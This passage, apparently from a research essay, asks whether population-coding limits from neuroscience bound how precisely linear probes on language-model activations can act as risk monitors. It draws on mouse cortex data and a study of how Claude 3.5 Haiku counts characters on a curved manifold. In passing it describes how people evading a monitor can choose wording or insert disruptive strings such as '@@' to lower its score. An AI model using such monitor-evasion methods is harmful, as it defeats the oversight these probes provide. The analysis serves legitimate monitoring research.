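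An animal's behaviour is weak evidence that the information in its neurons levels off. The animal may perform no better than one of its neurons because the neurons share noise, or because the rest of its brain makes poor use of their signals. Similarly, a probe's ability to read a quantity from a language model's activations does not show that the model uses it.

### How the noise and the signal line up

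Moosavi and colleagues reanalyzed recordings by Stringer and colleagues to test whether the information in them has a ceiling. They used data from five mice, with 17,631 to 21,469 neurons each and about 1,000 trials per degree of orientation. All the gratings were oriented between 43 and 47 degrees, and the researchers measured how well a decoder could tell those above 45 degrees from the rest.

Their test breaks information down by direction. A direction with noise variance λᵢ and a share cos²φᵢ of the signal contributes |f′|²cos²φᵢ/λᵢ. For random subsets of N neurons, they ranked the directions from noisiest to quietest and found two power laws.

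The noise follows the first one. Among the noisier directions, the variance of the one with rank i is roughly

λᵢ ∝ N / i^(1+α).

In mouse TX42, α was 0.164, so the tenth-noisiest direction had about 7% of the variance of the noisiest. The average α across the five mice was 0.18. Because of the factor N, the noise at any given rank grows as fast as the squared length of the signal, so these directions could limit the information if enough of the signal lies along them.

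The second law describes how much of it does:

cos²φᵢ ∝ λᵢ^γ.

If γ were zero, every direction would hold an equal share of the signal. The larger γ is, the more the signal is concentrated in the noisy directions. TX42 had a γ of 1.415, so a direction with half the noise of another holds about 37% as much signal.

Putting both laws into the formula shows whether information can grow forever. Because |f′|² grows in proportion to N and the shares of the signal must add up to one, the powers of N cancel, and the direction with rank i contributes an amount proportional to 1/i^p, where p = (1 + α)(γ − 1). The total is

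I ∝ 1 + 1/2^p + 1/3^p + … + 1/N^p.

If p is greater than 1, this sum approaches a finite limit however many terms it has. If p is 1 or less, it grows without limit. Setting p to 1 gives the critical value of γ:

γc = (2 + α)/(1 + α).

Below the critical value, the information grows as N^(1−p). For TX42, the critical value is 1.859, well above the measured 1.415, which makes p about 0.48, so the information grows roughly as N^0.52. In all five mice, the signal lay disproportionately along the noisy directions, enough to make growth slower than linear but not enough to stop it.

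A limited number of trials distorts both exponents. It makes the largest noise variances look too large and the smallest too small, and it blurs the angles between signal and noise. To get the value of 1.415, Moosavi and colleagues estimated γ from increasing numbers of trials and extrapolated to an infinite number. They also tried a fuller correction, which adjusts the assumed noise and alignment until simulated measurements match the real ones. Across the five mice, this gave an average α of 0.10 (standard deviation 0.02) and an average γ of 1.26 (standard deviation 0.20). The critical value rose to 1.91, and every mouse was still below it. At these averages, information would grow faster, as about N^0.71.

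A second analysis supports the result. The researchers divided each neuron's activity by its standard deviation and found that the noise spectrum fell off gradually. By their theory, a decline this gradual means that even the largest noise variances grow more slowly than N, so information can't level off, whatever the alignment. Rescaling neurons doesn't change what a linear reader can extract, so the two analyses should agree.

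### What the answer depends on

None of these researchers recorded the whole visual cortex, so each conclusion about large populations depends on an assumption about neurons that nobody measured.

The main weakness in the analysis by Rumyantsev and colleagues is that it reduces the recordings to five dimensions. The same method produced a false ceiling in simulations by Moosavi and colleagues. Recordings by Kafashan and colleagues show that directions with little noise variance can hold much of the information. The directions that held 90% of the noise variance contained only 59% of the information, and recovering 90% of the information took 87% of all directions. Partial least squares chooses directions by their signal instead of their noise, so it need not lose as much information, but five directions still leave out nearly all of those with little noise.

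Rumyantsev and colleagues checked for this kind of error by repeating their analysis with a regression that uses all the neurons and penalises large weights. The plateau remained, and the same regression also gave a plateau on recordings released by Stringer and colleagues. In simulations where information had no ceiling, neither method produced a false plateau, even when the whole population shared a large fluctuation. But as Moosavi and colleagues argue, penalising large weights also makes it harder to use directions in which activity varies little. The simulations also contained independent noise with at most one shared fluctuation, so they didn't test the effect of the long series of gradually weaker fluctuations that Moosavi and colleagues found in real neurons.

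The fit by Kafashan and colleagues keeps all the dimensions, but it assumes that information would grow linearly without the limiting noise. If that assumption is dropped, a good fit no longer shows that information levels off. If I is any rising curve measured up to some number of neurons, and ε is small enough that εI stays below 1, then setting I₀ to I/(1 − εI) makes the formula I₀/(1 + εI₀) reproduce the curve exactly, whether or not the real information has a ceiling. The researchers tried a version in which I₀ starts slowly and then speeds up, which fitted worse, but they didn't try a power law. They also acknowledge that information might start growing linearly again in larger populations, which only a recording of every neuron could rule out.

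Moosavi and colleagues also extrapolate a long way. They estimated γ from subsets of up to about 2,500 neurons, because reliable estimates need many trials per neuron, and then assumed that the two power laws hold for larger populations. The primary visual cortex has over a hundred times as many neurons. A weak differential component could have little effect on the exponents in a few thousand neurons and still stop information from growing in a few hundred thousand. In their simulations, the method was also less reliable when γ was large, which is when information is most likely to level off, because the shares of the signal in low-noise directions become too small to measure well.

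The microscope's scanning speed may also affect how clearly information levels off. Stringer and colleagues scanned their neurons about 3 times a second, compared with 30 times for Kafashan and colleagues. Kafashan and colleagues argue that slower scanning adds noise to the measurements and makes information level off more gradually. If so, a ceiling may be hardest to see in the recordings with the most neurons.

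Both sides accept that information must stop growing at some point, since the cortex can't have more information about a picture than the eye sends it. Moosavi and colleagues leave this limit and the finite number of neurons out of their theory. "Without bound" therefore describes what would happen if the noise pattern they measured continued in an imaginary population of unlimited size. In practice, the two sides disagree about whether information levels off within the visual cortex or would still be rising once all its neurons were included.

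On that narrower question, the plateau at about 1,000 neurons looks like the least secure result, because it is based on the fewest dimensions and Stringer and colleagues decoded orientation much more precisely from larger populations. A ceiling that takes tens of thousands of neurons to approach is much harder to rule out. The table shows how much the best linear reader's error would fall under each account with ten times as many neurons. These figures are calculated from the fitted curves and exponents, and the last column extrapolates beyond all of the recordings.

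| How information grows | Fall in error from 1,000 to 10,000 neurons | Fall in error from 10,000 to 100,000 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to N, as with independent noise | 68% | 68% |
| As N^0.71, from the bias-corrected averages of Moosavi and colleagues | 56% | 56% |
| As N^0.52, from their fit to mouse TX42 | 45% | 45% |
| To a ceiling, with 95% at 48,000 neurons, as Kafashan and colleagues estimate | 40% | 10% |
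| To a ceiling, with half at 530 neurons, as Rumyantsev and colleagues estimate | 17% | 2% |

Between 1,000 and 10,000 neurons, unlimited growth as N^0.52 gives almost the same improvement as a ceiling of the kind Kafashan and colleagues propose. The two differ clearly only in larger populations. A small change in the assumed growth can therefore remove the limit while barely changing what an experimenter could observe.

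Even if information grows without limit, precision improves slowly. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the information, so when information grows as N^0.52, the error falls only as about N^−0.26. Doubling the number of neurons then reduces the error by 16%, and halving the error takes about 15 times as many neurons, compared with four times as many if the noise were independent. Even at the faster rate of N^0.71, halving the error takes seven times as many. Shared noise can therefore keep a monitor with a fixed number of units from gaining much precision, even if information never levels off.

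## Whether the bounds apply to a language model

The bounds on precision come from variation between repeats of the same stimulus, which a language model lacks. Its forward pass, which is one run of a text through all the layers, returns the same activations, apart from rounding, whenever the weights and the text are the same. If Σ is zero, the linear Fisher information has no finite value and the smallest possible error is zero. An engineer can also rerun any input and record every unit, whereas the dispute over the mouse cortex depended on neurons that nobody had recorded. On this argument, a monitor's errors come from a badly built probe, and the neuroscience is irrelevant.

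Rounding errors are too weakly correlated to restore the analogy. *Normalized Architectures are Natively 4-Bit* (2026) measures these errors in transformers that store each weight and activation in only 4 bits. Each output of a layer is a sum of 4,096 products, and the errors in those products had an average correlation of about 10⁻⁶, which raises the variance of the sum by only 0.4% over what independent errors would give. A probe's score is also a sum of products, so its rounding errors should behave like independent noise, which a reader can average away.

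*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) compares what a monitor can learn from a model's text and from its activations. For a reader who knows the weights, the text and the activations at all layers and positions are equally informative about any fact. Such a reader could compute the activations from the text, and could recover the text from the activations because the first layer encodes every token. A reader who doesn't know the weights can learn more from the activations, because these also depend on the weights and may reveal a disposition that fine-tuning gave the model and that the text doesn't show.

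If the text settles a fact, such as whether a user asked about trademarks, no reader of activations can do better than a perfect reader of the text. Denamganaï gave monitors one true description of a conversation and eight altered ones. A language model that read the transcript almost always ranked the true description first. Another monitor read only a second model's English account of a single activation. It closed 12% of the gap between a baseline with mismatched evidence and a perfect ranking for Qwen2.5-7B, and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B. The activations were more useful for judging whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer, which the text leaves open. Denamganaï found the truth by running the model again without the hint, and a linear probe could detect the hint's influence in the activations.

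The text and the activations contain the same amount of information, but as Denamganaï points out, a reader with limited computing power may be unable to extract it. Someone who knows the weights still has to run the model and work out what the activations mean, and a linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of them. A deterministic model always produces the same activations for a given prompt, but a monitor still needs a function that converts them into a risk estimate.

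### Variation between prompts

Repeating a measurement on a mouse reduces the error because the noise differs on each trial and averages out. Rerunning a prompt through a language model reproduces the same error, so averaging doesn't help. If a probe scores "How can I kill a Python process?" too high, it will do so on every run. The error varies only between prompts, and a deployed monitor constantly receives new ones.

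*Revealing nonlinear neural decoding* separates these two kinds of variation. The paper calls variation internal noise if it remains when everything about the stimulus is fixed, and external noise if it comes from nuisance properties while only the relevant quantity is fixed. If ν stands for the nuisance properties, the noise covariance is the sum of two parts:

Σ = average internal covariance + covariance of f(θ, ν) as ν varies.

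In a language model, the internal part of the variation is almost zero, but the external part is not. The derivation of linear Fisher information used only the averages and covariances of the activations at a fixed θ, so it holds whatever causes the variation. Applying it to language models is an inference, but the only new step is to treat prompts as random draws from some population.

That step makes Σ a property of both the prompts and the network. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, likewise treats readings of single units as distributions over a population that a researcher has chosen. Wilam measured how strongly the units of OpenCoder-1.5B, a small code model, respond to Python constructs such as the for loop. A program generated the prompts and drew each construct's surroundings, such as variable names and nesting, at the rates found in real Python files. A second draw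 of surroundings gave slightly different readings, and Wilam used that difference as the unit of noise. Giving the same prompts different weights, as if some surroundings were more common, shifted the readings by a median of 2.34 noise units, although the model had not changed.

Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, come closest to measuring linear Fisher information in language models. They took sentences that mention a person's gender, race, religion or age, and calculated

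d′² = ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ,

where Δ is the gap between the average activations of two groups, such as sentences about men and about women. In three of their six models they also replaced the template sentences with natural paraphrases, and d′ fell in all twelve cases. For gender in Qwen2.5-7B it fell from 8.3 to 2.8. Because information is proportional to the square of d′, this is almost a ninefold loss. The AUC fell only from 1.000 to 0.984, so it hid most of the change. The paraphrases may have altered Δ as well as Σ, and the published figures don't separate the two.

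Gender in these sentences is a yes-or-no property with an explicit marker. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of linear Fisher information for a graded, safety-relevant quantity in a language model, although several studies measure something related:

- *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) uses a Fisher matrix for the model's output. It describes how sharply the probabilities of the next token change when the activations move, which is a different question from how well the activations reveal a property of the input.
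- *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) estimates how much information a transformer's internal summary of its input carries about which random process generated that input. The answer is one of a list of processes, so there is no slope f′ to measure.
- Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal do study Fisher information about a continuous quantity, and find that training concentrates it near the boundaries between categories. But they assume the noise, use toy data and handwritten digits, and need a substitute measure for deep networks, where the real one is hard to compute.

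### Features that share dimensions

A linear reader might be able to avoid all error even with nuisance variation. Llama-3.1-8B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so a reader can choose weights at right angles to as many as 4,095 directions. If nuisance properties moved the activations along fewer directions than that, the reader could usually cancel all their effects and still respond to the risk.

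A language model probably has too many features for their directions to all be at right angles to one another. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) describes a common hypothesis that activations are sums of features, each with its own direction, and that the features greatly outnumber the dimensions. If so, some features must interfere with one another.

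Suppose a model has only two units, and that risk moves the activations along (1, 0) and topic moves them along (0.6, 0.8). A linear reader with weights (1, −0.75) registers risk in full and is unaffected by topic, so it makes no errors. Now suppose the prompt's length also moves the activations, along (0.6, −0.8), and that topic and length vary independently, each with a variance of 1. No weights can cancel both topic and length without also cancelling risk. The noise covariance is diagonal, with entries 0.72 and 1.28, so the information about risk is 1/0.72, or about 1.39. The best linear reader's typical error is about 0.85, nearly the full width of a risk scale from 0 to 1.

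Hai and Li give formulas for how much a single overlapping property reduces a probe's d′ when there is also background noise. If the cosine between the property's direction and the signal direction is 0.6, and the property's variance is four times that of the background, the best probe loses 16% of its d′ and a probe that points along the signal direction loses 36%.

Under the same hypothesis, any one prompt activates only a small fraction of the features. A nonlinear reader might therefore identify the active ones and subtract their effects. A linear probe has to use the same weights for every prompt, so variation from all the features affects its reading.

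### The true risk and the model's estimate of it

If a model's activations depend on risk only through the model's own estimate, an error δ in that estimate acts like an error in the input. This error is differential noise when a monitor is used to read the true risk, but signal when it is used to read the model's estimate.

Suppose δ has a standard deviation of 15 points on a 100-point scale and is independent of the other noise. The error in reading the estimate is 1/√I₀, where I₀ is the information about the estimate. The variance of δ then adds to the variance of any unbiased reading of the true risk.

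| Information about the model's estimate | Error in reading the model's estimate | Error in reading the true risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10.0 points | 18.0 points |
| 400 | 5.0 points | 15.8 points |
| 1,600 | 2.5 points | 15.2 points |

From the first row to the last, the error about the model's estimate falls by three quarters, but the error about the true risk falls by only a sixth. A developer who saw only the last column might think the probe had stopped improving.

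Lange and Haefner (2022) make the same distinction for brains in *Task-induced neural covariability as a signature of approximate Bayesian learning and inference*. They consider an animal whose sensory neurons represent its beliefs about a stimulus, which combine what it sees with what it expects. They show that once the animal has learned a task, changes in its expectations move the neurons' activity in nearly the same direction as changes in the stimulus do. An experimenter who holds the stimulus fixed will therefore see differential correlations, even though the activity accurately represents a changing belief.

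Liu, Pletenev and colleagues (2026), in *Task learning increases information redundancy of neural responses in macaque visual cortex*, tested this prediction while two monkeys learned to discriminate orientations. At the start of training, shuffling trials to remove shared noise made almost no difference to the information. By the end, about half of the information per neuron was redundant. The total information in the recorded neurons still did not fall, and in three of the four training periods it rose as the monkeys improved. Liu and colleagues conclude that the neurons had come to share information about the task. The growing correlations were therefore not enough to show that learning had made the code worse.

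Applying the bounds to language models is an inference. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) offers some support from much simpler networks, which learned to infer a hidden cause from the variables it influences. Different variables moved the residual stream along the same direction, and misleading evidence would presumably move it along that direction too.

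The assumption that activations depend on risk only through the model's estimate is probably too strong. A model may overrate a request's risk because of one alarming word, while other directions in its activations still record that word and its context. A monitor could then learn to correct the mistake. But if the risk depends on the user's intentions and the text doesn't reveal them, the activations contain nothing that could correct the error. Suppose the 15-point error combines two independent errors, one of 9 points from misreading the text and one of 12 points from facts missing from it (9² + 12² = 15²). A perfect monitor could remove the 9-point error, but its estimate of the true risk would still have a 12-point error.

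Hai and Li built a test that contains this second kind of error. They mixed sentences that mention a demographic group with sentences that don't, and labelled the latter at random. They calculated from their theory that when only 30% of the sentences mentioned a group, no reader, linear or not, could exceed an AUC of about 0.755. The probes reached 0.67 to 0.73, compared with 1.000 when every sentence mentioned a group. Most of that drop comes from the random labels, which nobody could have predicted from the text.

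A probe's training labels determine whether it learns to predict the true quantity or the model's estimate of it. A probe trained on human judgements of harm learns to predict the true risk as reviewers see it. A probe for the model's own estimate needs labels that come from the model's behaviour, as in Denamganaï's comparison of answers with and without a hint. A monitor for whether a model thinks someone is testing it should target the model's estimate, so that it also flags cases where the model mistakes an ordinary request for a test.

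### Assumptions that fail

The conversion between AUC and d′ and the bias correction for small samples both assume that nuisance variation follows a bell curve, which it may not. Slatton, Chou and Chung (2026) note in *Linear Readout of Neural Manifolds with Continuous Variables* that earlier studies often assumed simple noise distributions, whereas properties such as an image's background create more complex variation.

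Depending on the shape of the noise, a nonlinear reader can be far more accurate than the linear bound suggests. Suppose one activation equals the risk, between 0 and 1, plus 1 for prompts about chemistry and minus 1 for prompts about cooking, with both topics equally common. An unbiased linear reader of that activation has a typical error of 1, which is as large as the whole range of risk and makes the reader useless. A nonlinear reader makes no errors, because values above 1 come only from chemistry and values below 0 only from cooking, so it can subtract the shift. *Revealing nonlinear neural decoding* gives a more extreme case, a model neuron whose response to an edge changes sign when black and white swap places. Averaged over both versions, its response is the same at every orientation, so f′ is zero and a linear reader can't recover the orientation, but a reader that squares the response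 can.

Fisher information also describes small changes, whereas a risk monitor has to compare cases as different as a recipe and a cyberattack. If the average activations lie on a curve, the straight-line distance between two of them can stop growing while the difference in risk keeps increasing. Hai and Li show that on a sphere this distance cannot exceed the diameter, which limits how well a linear probe can separate even very different cases.

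The bounds also assume that the noise does not depend on the monitor. People who want to evade a monitor can choose wording that lowers its score, so their prompts are not a random sample of ordinary traffic, and a Σ measured on that traffic may understate the errors they can cause. Training a model against a probe can also change what the probe reads.

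## Character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku: a quantity stored on a curve

Anyone can count the characters on a line of text exactly, so the count is a better test than risk of how precisely a probe can read a graded quantity. Researchers can only check a probe for risk against somebody's judgement. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026, first appeared online in October 2025), Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model from Anthropic, keeps this count.

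Models need the character count because source code, emails and court rulings often wrap at a fixed width, so predicting the next token includes predicting where the line will break. But each token reaches the model as an arbitrary number that doesn't indicate the token's length. The model has to add up the lengths of the tokens since the last line break, subtract that total from the line width it infers from earlier lines, and compare the remaining space with the length of the next word.

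In one prompt, the lines wrap at 50 characters, and the last line is 42 characters long after the word "called". The next word should be "aluminum", which needs ten characters with its space and full stop, so Haiku predicts a line break. When the sentence describes tin instead, the word fits and Haiku predicts "tin". On prose wrapped at various widths, Haiku predicted line breaks in the right places with high probability by the third line.

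### How a high R² can hide an error of several characters

A linear probe on the activations after layer 1 predicts the character count with an R² of 0.985. Gurnee and colleagues also trained a separate logistic probe for each count from 1 to 150. Together, these probes assign a probability to every count, and their root mean squared error was about 5 characters.

The two results are compatible. If every count from 1 to 150 is equally common, the counts have a standard deviation of 43.3. With an R² of 0.985, the root-mean-square error is √0.015, or 12%, of the standard deviation, which is 5.3 characters. Small counts are more common in practice, because every line includes them and only long lines reach the large ones. If line widths from 15 to 150 each supply the same number of tokens, the standard deviation is about 33 and the error about 4.1 characters.

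So the linear probe is roughly as accurate on average as the 150 logistic ones. A curve can produce the same R² as a straight line, so this result doesn't show that the model stores the count along a straight line. Suppose that the activations moved round half a circle as the count rose from 1 to 150, with no noise. The best linear probe would read the cosine of the angle, with an R² of 96/π⁴, or 0.986. The typical error would be 5.2 characters, entirely because of the bend. The probe would read about 14 characters too high at the start of the range and 14 too low at the end, with errors of up to 6 in between.

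Haiku's curve is more complicated than a half circle. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations of all tokens with the same count, which gave 150 average vectors, and six dimensions held 95% of the variance among them. The curve looks like a helix in the first three dimensions and twists further in the other three. Extra dimensions can help a linear probe, because it can combine them to make its output rise more evenly with the count. For example, giving the half circle an extra dimension that follows the cosine of three times the angle would cut the probe's error from 5.2 characters to 2.1. Capacity theory for linear readers addresses when a suitable combination exists.

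The researchers first found the count through features, which are directions that a separate network learns from activations without labels. Ten features cover the range, each active over its own stretch of the line. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. At most counts, two features are active, and their relative strengths locate the count between them, as place cells in a mouse's brain locate the animal on a track. The stretches get wider at larger counts, so the model is probably less precise late in a long line than early on. A single average error of 5 characters would hide this difference.

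Some of that error probably comes from the model rather than the probes, because Haiku's first estimate of the count is rough. Haiku computes it with attention heads, components that copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. Several heads in layer 0 estimate how many tokens have passed since the last line break, multiply by a typical token length of about four characters, and adjust if recent tokens were unusually long or short. The combined output of five such heads predicts the count with an R² of 0.93. Using 11 heads from the first two layers raises this to 0.97, and the representation becomes still more precise in the next two layers.

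### Why the path bends

If the model stored counts at equal steps along a straight line from the origin, the vector for 150 would be 150 times as long as the vector for 1. Transformers handle such a large range of lengths badly. Smaller steps would keep the vectors short, but then noise could easily shift the vector for one count to that of the next.

Normalisation makes the problem worse because each layer rescales the activations to a standard length before using them, which keeps their direction but discards most of the information in their length. The directions from the origin to the points on a straight line span at most 180 degrees, however long the line is. With 150 counts on the line, neighbours would be at most about 1.2 degrees apart on average. Giving each count its own dimension would separate them perfectly but use 150 dimensions on one quantity.

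A curve in a few dimensions is a compromise. Take a simplified case in which the quantity runs round a circle and θ is the angle. The simplest code is (cos θ, sin θ). A five-dimensional code could be

f(θ) = (1, √2 cos θ, √2 sin θ, √2 cos 2θ, √2 sin 2θ)/√5.

Both codes have length 1 at every angle, so normalisation doesn't change them. But the second moves √2 times as far for the same change in θ, which doubles the squared length of f′. If the noise is equal and independent in every dimension, the linear Fisher information also doubles, and the smallest possible local error falls by 29%.

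The cost is that some distant values start to look alike. In the five-dimensional code, the cosine similarity of two points separated by an angle Δ is

(1 + 2 cos Δ + 2 cos 2Δ)/5.

The similarity between two points on the circle falls from 1 when they coincide to 0 when they are 72 degrees apart and −0.25 at about 104 degrees. It then rises to 0.2 for points on opposite sides, which are more alike than points 104 degrees apart. Gurnee and colleagues call this pattern "ringing" and found it in Haiku's average activations, in the weights of the logistic probes and in the directions of the ten features.

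They argue that ringing is the best available result when the vectors must fit in a few dimensions. Ideally, each count's vector would be similar to its neighbours' and at right angles to all the others, but that takes about as many dimensions as there are counts, and the closest approximation in a few dimensions has ripples. The same pattern appeared in a simulation of 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, where each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled the rest.

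### Small errors and large ones

Ripples matter because they can produce a different kind of error. In *Superlinear Precision and Memory in Simple Population Codes*, Kim, Fiete and Schwab (2020) picture a reader that takes a noisy point and finds the nearest place on the curve. Weak noise leads it to a neighbouring value, which is a local error. Strong noise can push the point closer to a distant stretch of the curve, and then the reading is badly wrong. If p is the probability of a large error, the mean squared error is approximately

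(1 − p) × (mean squared local error) + p × (mean squared large error).

Fisher information covers only the first term, so the true error can be far above the Cramér–Rao bound.

A root mean squared error of 5 characters could mean that a typical reading is off by about 5, or that 399 readings in 400 are typically off by 4 and the other is off by 60. For a risk monitor, the second case would be much worse if the rare large error led it to rate a severe attack as harmless.

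Lenninger, Skoglund and colleagues (2023), in *Are single-peaked tuning curves tuned for speed rather than accuracy?*, found this problem in simulations of 600 neurons. In one population, each neuron responded to a single range of the stimulus, while in another, many neurons responded to several regularly spaced ranges. The second arrangement gives more Fisher information but makes distant values easier to confuse. Given enough time to collect spikes, the second population had the lower mean squared error but still made occasional errors that spanned the whole stimulus range. They conclude that mean squared error is a poor measure of reliability until such errors are gone.

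Maximising Fisher information alone may therefore produce a bad code. In the neurons that Kim and colleagues studied, narrower responses lengthen the curve and reduce local errors, but make large errors more likely. With N neurons, maximising Fisher information alone gives a response width that shrinks as 1/N, whereas the width that minimises total error shrinks more slowly, as (ln N)/N.

A linear probe's error grows in proportion to the noise, so it does not jump suddenly in this way. A method that follows the curve avoids the linear probe's systematic errors but may use the wrong part of the curve.

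### How several heads measure the remaining space

Haiku has to compare the count with the line width to determine whether the next word fits. It stores the width on a similar curve at each line break. An attention head makes this comparison by taking the dot product of two vectors, one computed from the current token and one from an earlier token. If the count and the width were stored as single numbers, the dot product would only multiply them, so the result would rise whenever either number rose and would not peak where the two match.

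Because the character count and line width are each stored on a curve, an attention head can rotate one curve relative to the other. Gurnee and colleagues found "boundary heads" that line up each count with a slightly larger width, so the head attends strongly to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. Before the rotation, the cosine similarity between the probe directions for count and width never exceeds about 0.25. Afterwards it is close to 1 for the pairs that the head lines up. The curves' ripples also create weaker false matches, but attention largely suppresses them because it turns scores into weights exponentially, which favours the strongest match.

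One boundary head is not enough, because its output is nearly the same with 5 characters left as with 17. Haiku combines several heads with different offsets:

| Head | Where its output changes most, in characters remaining |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0–10 and 15–20 |
| 1 | 10–20 |
| 2 | 5–15 |

Each head's output lies almost along a line, but the sum of the outputs traces a curve in two dimensions, with the values evenly spaced along it. These two dimensions capture 92% of the variance in the averages for each number of characters remaining. A probe that read only one head's output would confuse 5 with 17, however much data it had.

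In Haiku's late layers, the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next token vary along almost perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, this boundary predicted line breaks with an AUC of 0.91. Some of its errors occur when Haiku predicts the wrong next word and so compares the remaining space with the wrong length.

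### Testing whether the model uses the curve

To test whether Haiku relies on the curve, the researchers changed its activations. When they set the count's subspace to zero at one early layer, Haiku's predictions became much worse where the next token was a line break and changed little elsewhere. They then replaced the average activation for 42 characters in the aluminium prompt with the averages for other counts. Making this replacement in only the six dimensions, at the last two tokens and in three early layers, changed whether Haiku broke the line.

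In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found a similar helix in Llama-3.1-8B. They trained the model to move its average activations towards an ideal version of that helix, without giving it the correct line breaks. Its average line-breaking error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3. Ordinary training on the correct breaks reduced the error to 4.6.

In a second task, which involved counting months, the same kind of training raised accuracy from 36.3% to 73.3%. But when Todd and colleagues copied just the trained dimensions of the improved activations into the original model, accuracy rose only to 37.3%. The improvement also depended on changes that training had made to other parts of the activations. A probe aimed at the known curve can therefore miss much of what determines behaviour.

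Gurnee and colleagues also found text that disrupts the count. Some of the counting heads normally attend to the previous line break, but they also attend to the characters "@@", which mark positions in listings of changes to code. Inserting "@@" into the aluminium prompt, without changing the length of the line, stopped Haiku from predicting the break. Of the 180 two-character strings the researchers tried, most had a moderate effect and left the line break as the top prediction, but a few, mostly from code, disrupted the prediction badly.

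A probe that reads the count after such an insertion would presumably reproduce the model's mistake. If a model's estimate of risk depends on similar shortcuts, an attacker could lower a monitor's score by adding a string that leaves the request just as dangerous.

### Probes matched to the shape

Linear probes do worse when a curve closes on itself. On a noise-free half circle, the best linear probe has an R² of 0.986, but on a full circle this drops to 6/π², or about 0.61. Over 150 values, the typical error rises from 5 to 27. Around the circle, the probe's output rises and then falls, so most outputs match two different values. A probe with two directions can recover the angle exactly. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) uses such a circular probe to read digits during three-digit arithmetic, where linear probes performed poorly.

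Whole numbers are the clearest case of a better-shaped probe changing the conclusion. Earlier linear probes read them inaccurately, which suggested that models store numbers imprecisely. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) tested the vectors that models start from when they process the numbers 0 to 999. They compared a linear probe, a probe that predicts the number's logarithm, a probe built from binary digits and a probe built from sine waves, testing each on numbers left out of its training. The sine-wave probe was nearly perfect on most models and consistently beat the others. It scored zero when the researchers shuffled the vectors, which indicates that it wasn't fitting noise.

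They counted a prediction as correct only if it rounded to exactly the right number. A probe whose errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 would pass this test only 8% of the time, even though its R² on numbers up to 999 would be above 0.999. The linear probes may therefore have been accurate enough for a monitor that needs only a rough value.

*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to the layers inside six models and to numbers in ordinary text, such as recipes and medical records. The paper's probe learns the frequency and phase of each sine wave, and its accuracy was above 90% at most layers. Probes trained on ordinary text also worked on artificial sums, but those trained on artificial sums failed to generalise to ordinary text.

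The method depends on knowing the shape in advance. Kadlčík and colleagues found that the sine-wave probe did poorly on OLMo 2 32B, although that model gets only 0.05% of additions wrong. The model clearly represents the numbers, so the low score means it doesn't store them in the form the probe was designed for. Nobody has established the shape for risk, and a probe designed for the wrong shape could fail in the same way.

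Another approach is to cover the curve with many linear probes. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of random numbers, from which the model infers the average of the distribution that produced them. The activations for different averages lie on a curve. A set of linear probes, one for each of nine averages between 300 and 700, identified the right average 87% of the time at the first layer and 99% at the last. But a single probe trained to tell 300 from 350 did worse further along the curve. A probe that distinguishes low risk from moderate risk might likewise be poor at distinguishing moderate from severe.

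When the curve's shape is unknown, a probe can include products of activations as well as weighted sums. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, tested a simple version on whether separate tokens agree, and its AUC was 0.17 to 0.20 higher than a linear probe's. In *Curvature Mismatch and Local Errors in Galaxy Property Estimation*, Lutterbach (2026) corrected linear probes for curvature in five networks' representations of galaxies, but local R² rose by only 0.006 to 0.010. Noise also limits the benefit because, as Hai and Li point out, a probe has to find its place on the curve before it can follow it, which becomes difficult when noise in all directions is appreciable compared with the curve's radius.

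### Whether sparse autoencoders find the curve

Gurnee and colleagues say they made little progress with probes alone, because they first trained them to read quantities that Haiku doesn't store cleanly, such as a mixture of count and line width. They learned what to look for from the ten features, which they found with a variant of the sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature is a single direction, so it isn't obvious that a dictionary should capture a curve.

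Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, warn that a larger dictionary might keep dividing a common curve into smaller pieces instead of finding rarer features. In one simulation with a single curve, a dictionary with room for 100 million features found only 3 million distinct ones. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether this happens in real models. It did not happen with Haiku's character count, where dictionaries of different sizes divided the range in much the same way, although some features also split by line width.

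Results from Llama-3.1-8B are less tidy. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, trained five kinds of sparse autoencoder and examined how they represented curves for quantities such as temperature and years. The autoencoders preserved the curves but spread each one over many more features than it has dimensions, and these features overlapped considerably. Among the features for years, some responded to the final digit and others carried information about the decade.

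This would be a problem for a monitor that relies on one feature, because the feature for 35 to 55 characters is inactive at both 10 and 100 characters. If a model stored risk in this way, a feature that responds to moderately risky requests could be inactive on the most dangerous ones, so a monitor would need the whole group of features. Bhalla and colleagues found that such groups are easier to identify by looking for features that tend to activate together, or to exclude one another, than by looking for features that point in similar directions. Their method recovered the known group for temperature and found a new one that tracks how uncertain a measurement is in scientific text.

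## Object position and size in monkey visual cortex: how many units a linear reader needs

The shape of a model's code for risk is unknown, so a measure of readability that works for any arrangement of activations would be useful. Slatton and colleagues developed one, called regression capacity, and tried it on recordings from the visual system of monkeys. It relates the largest error a linear reader makes to the number of units it reads.

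The theory divides a quantity into P levels. All the responses that share a level form a cloud in activation space, which the paper calls a manifold. If the quantity is an object's size, the responses within one cloud differ because the object's position and background differ. A linear reader with weights w succeeds if

|w·x − y| ≤ ε

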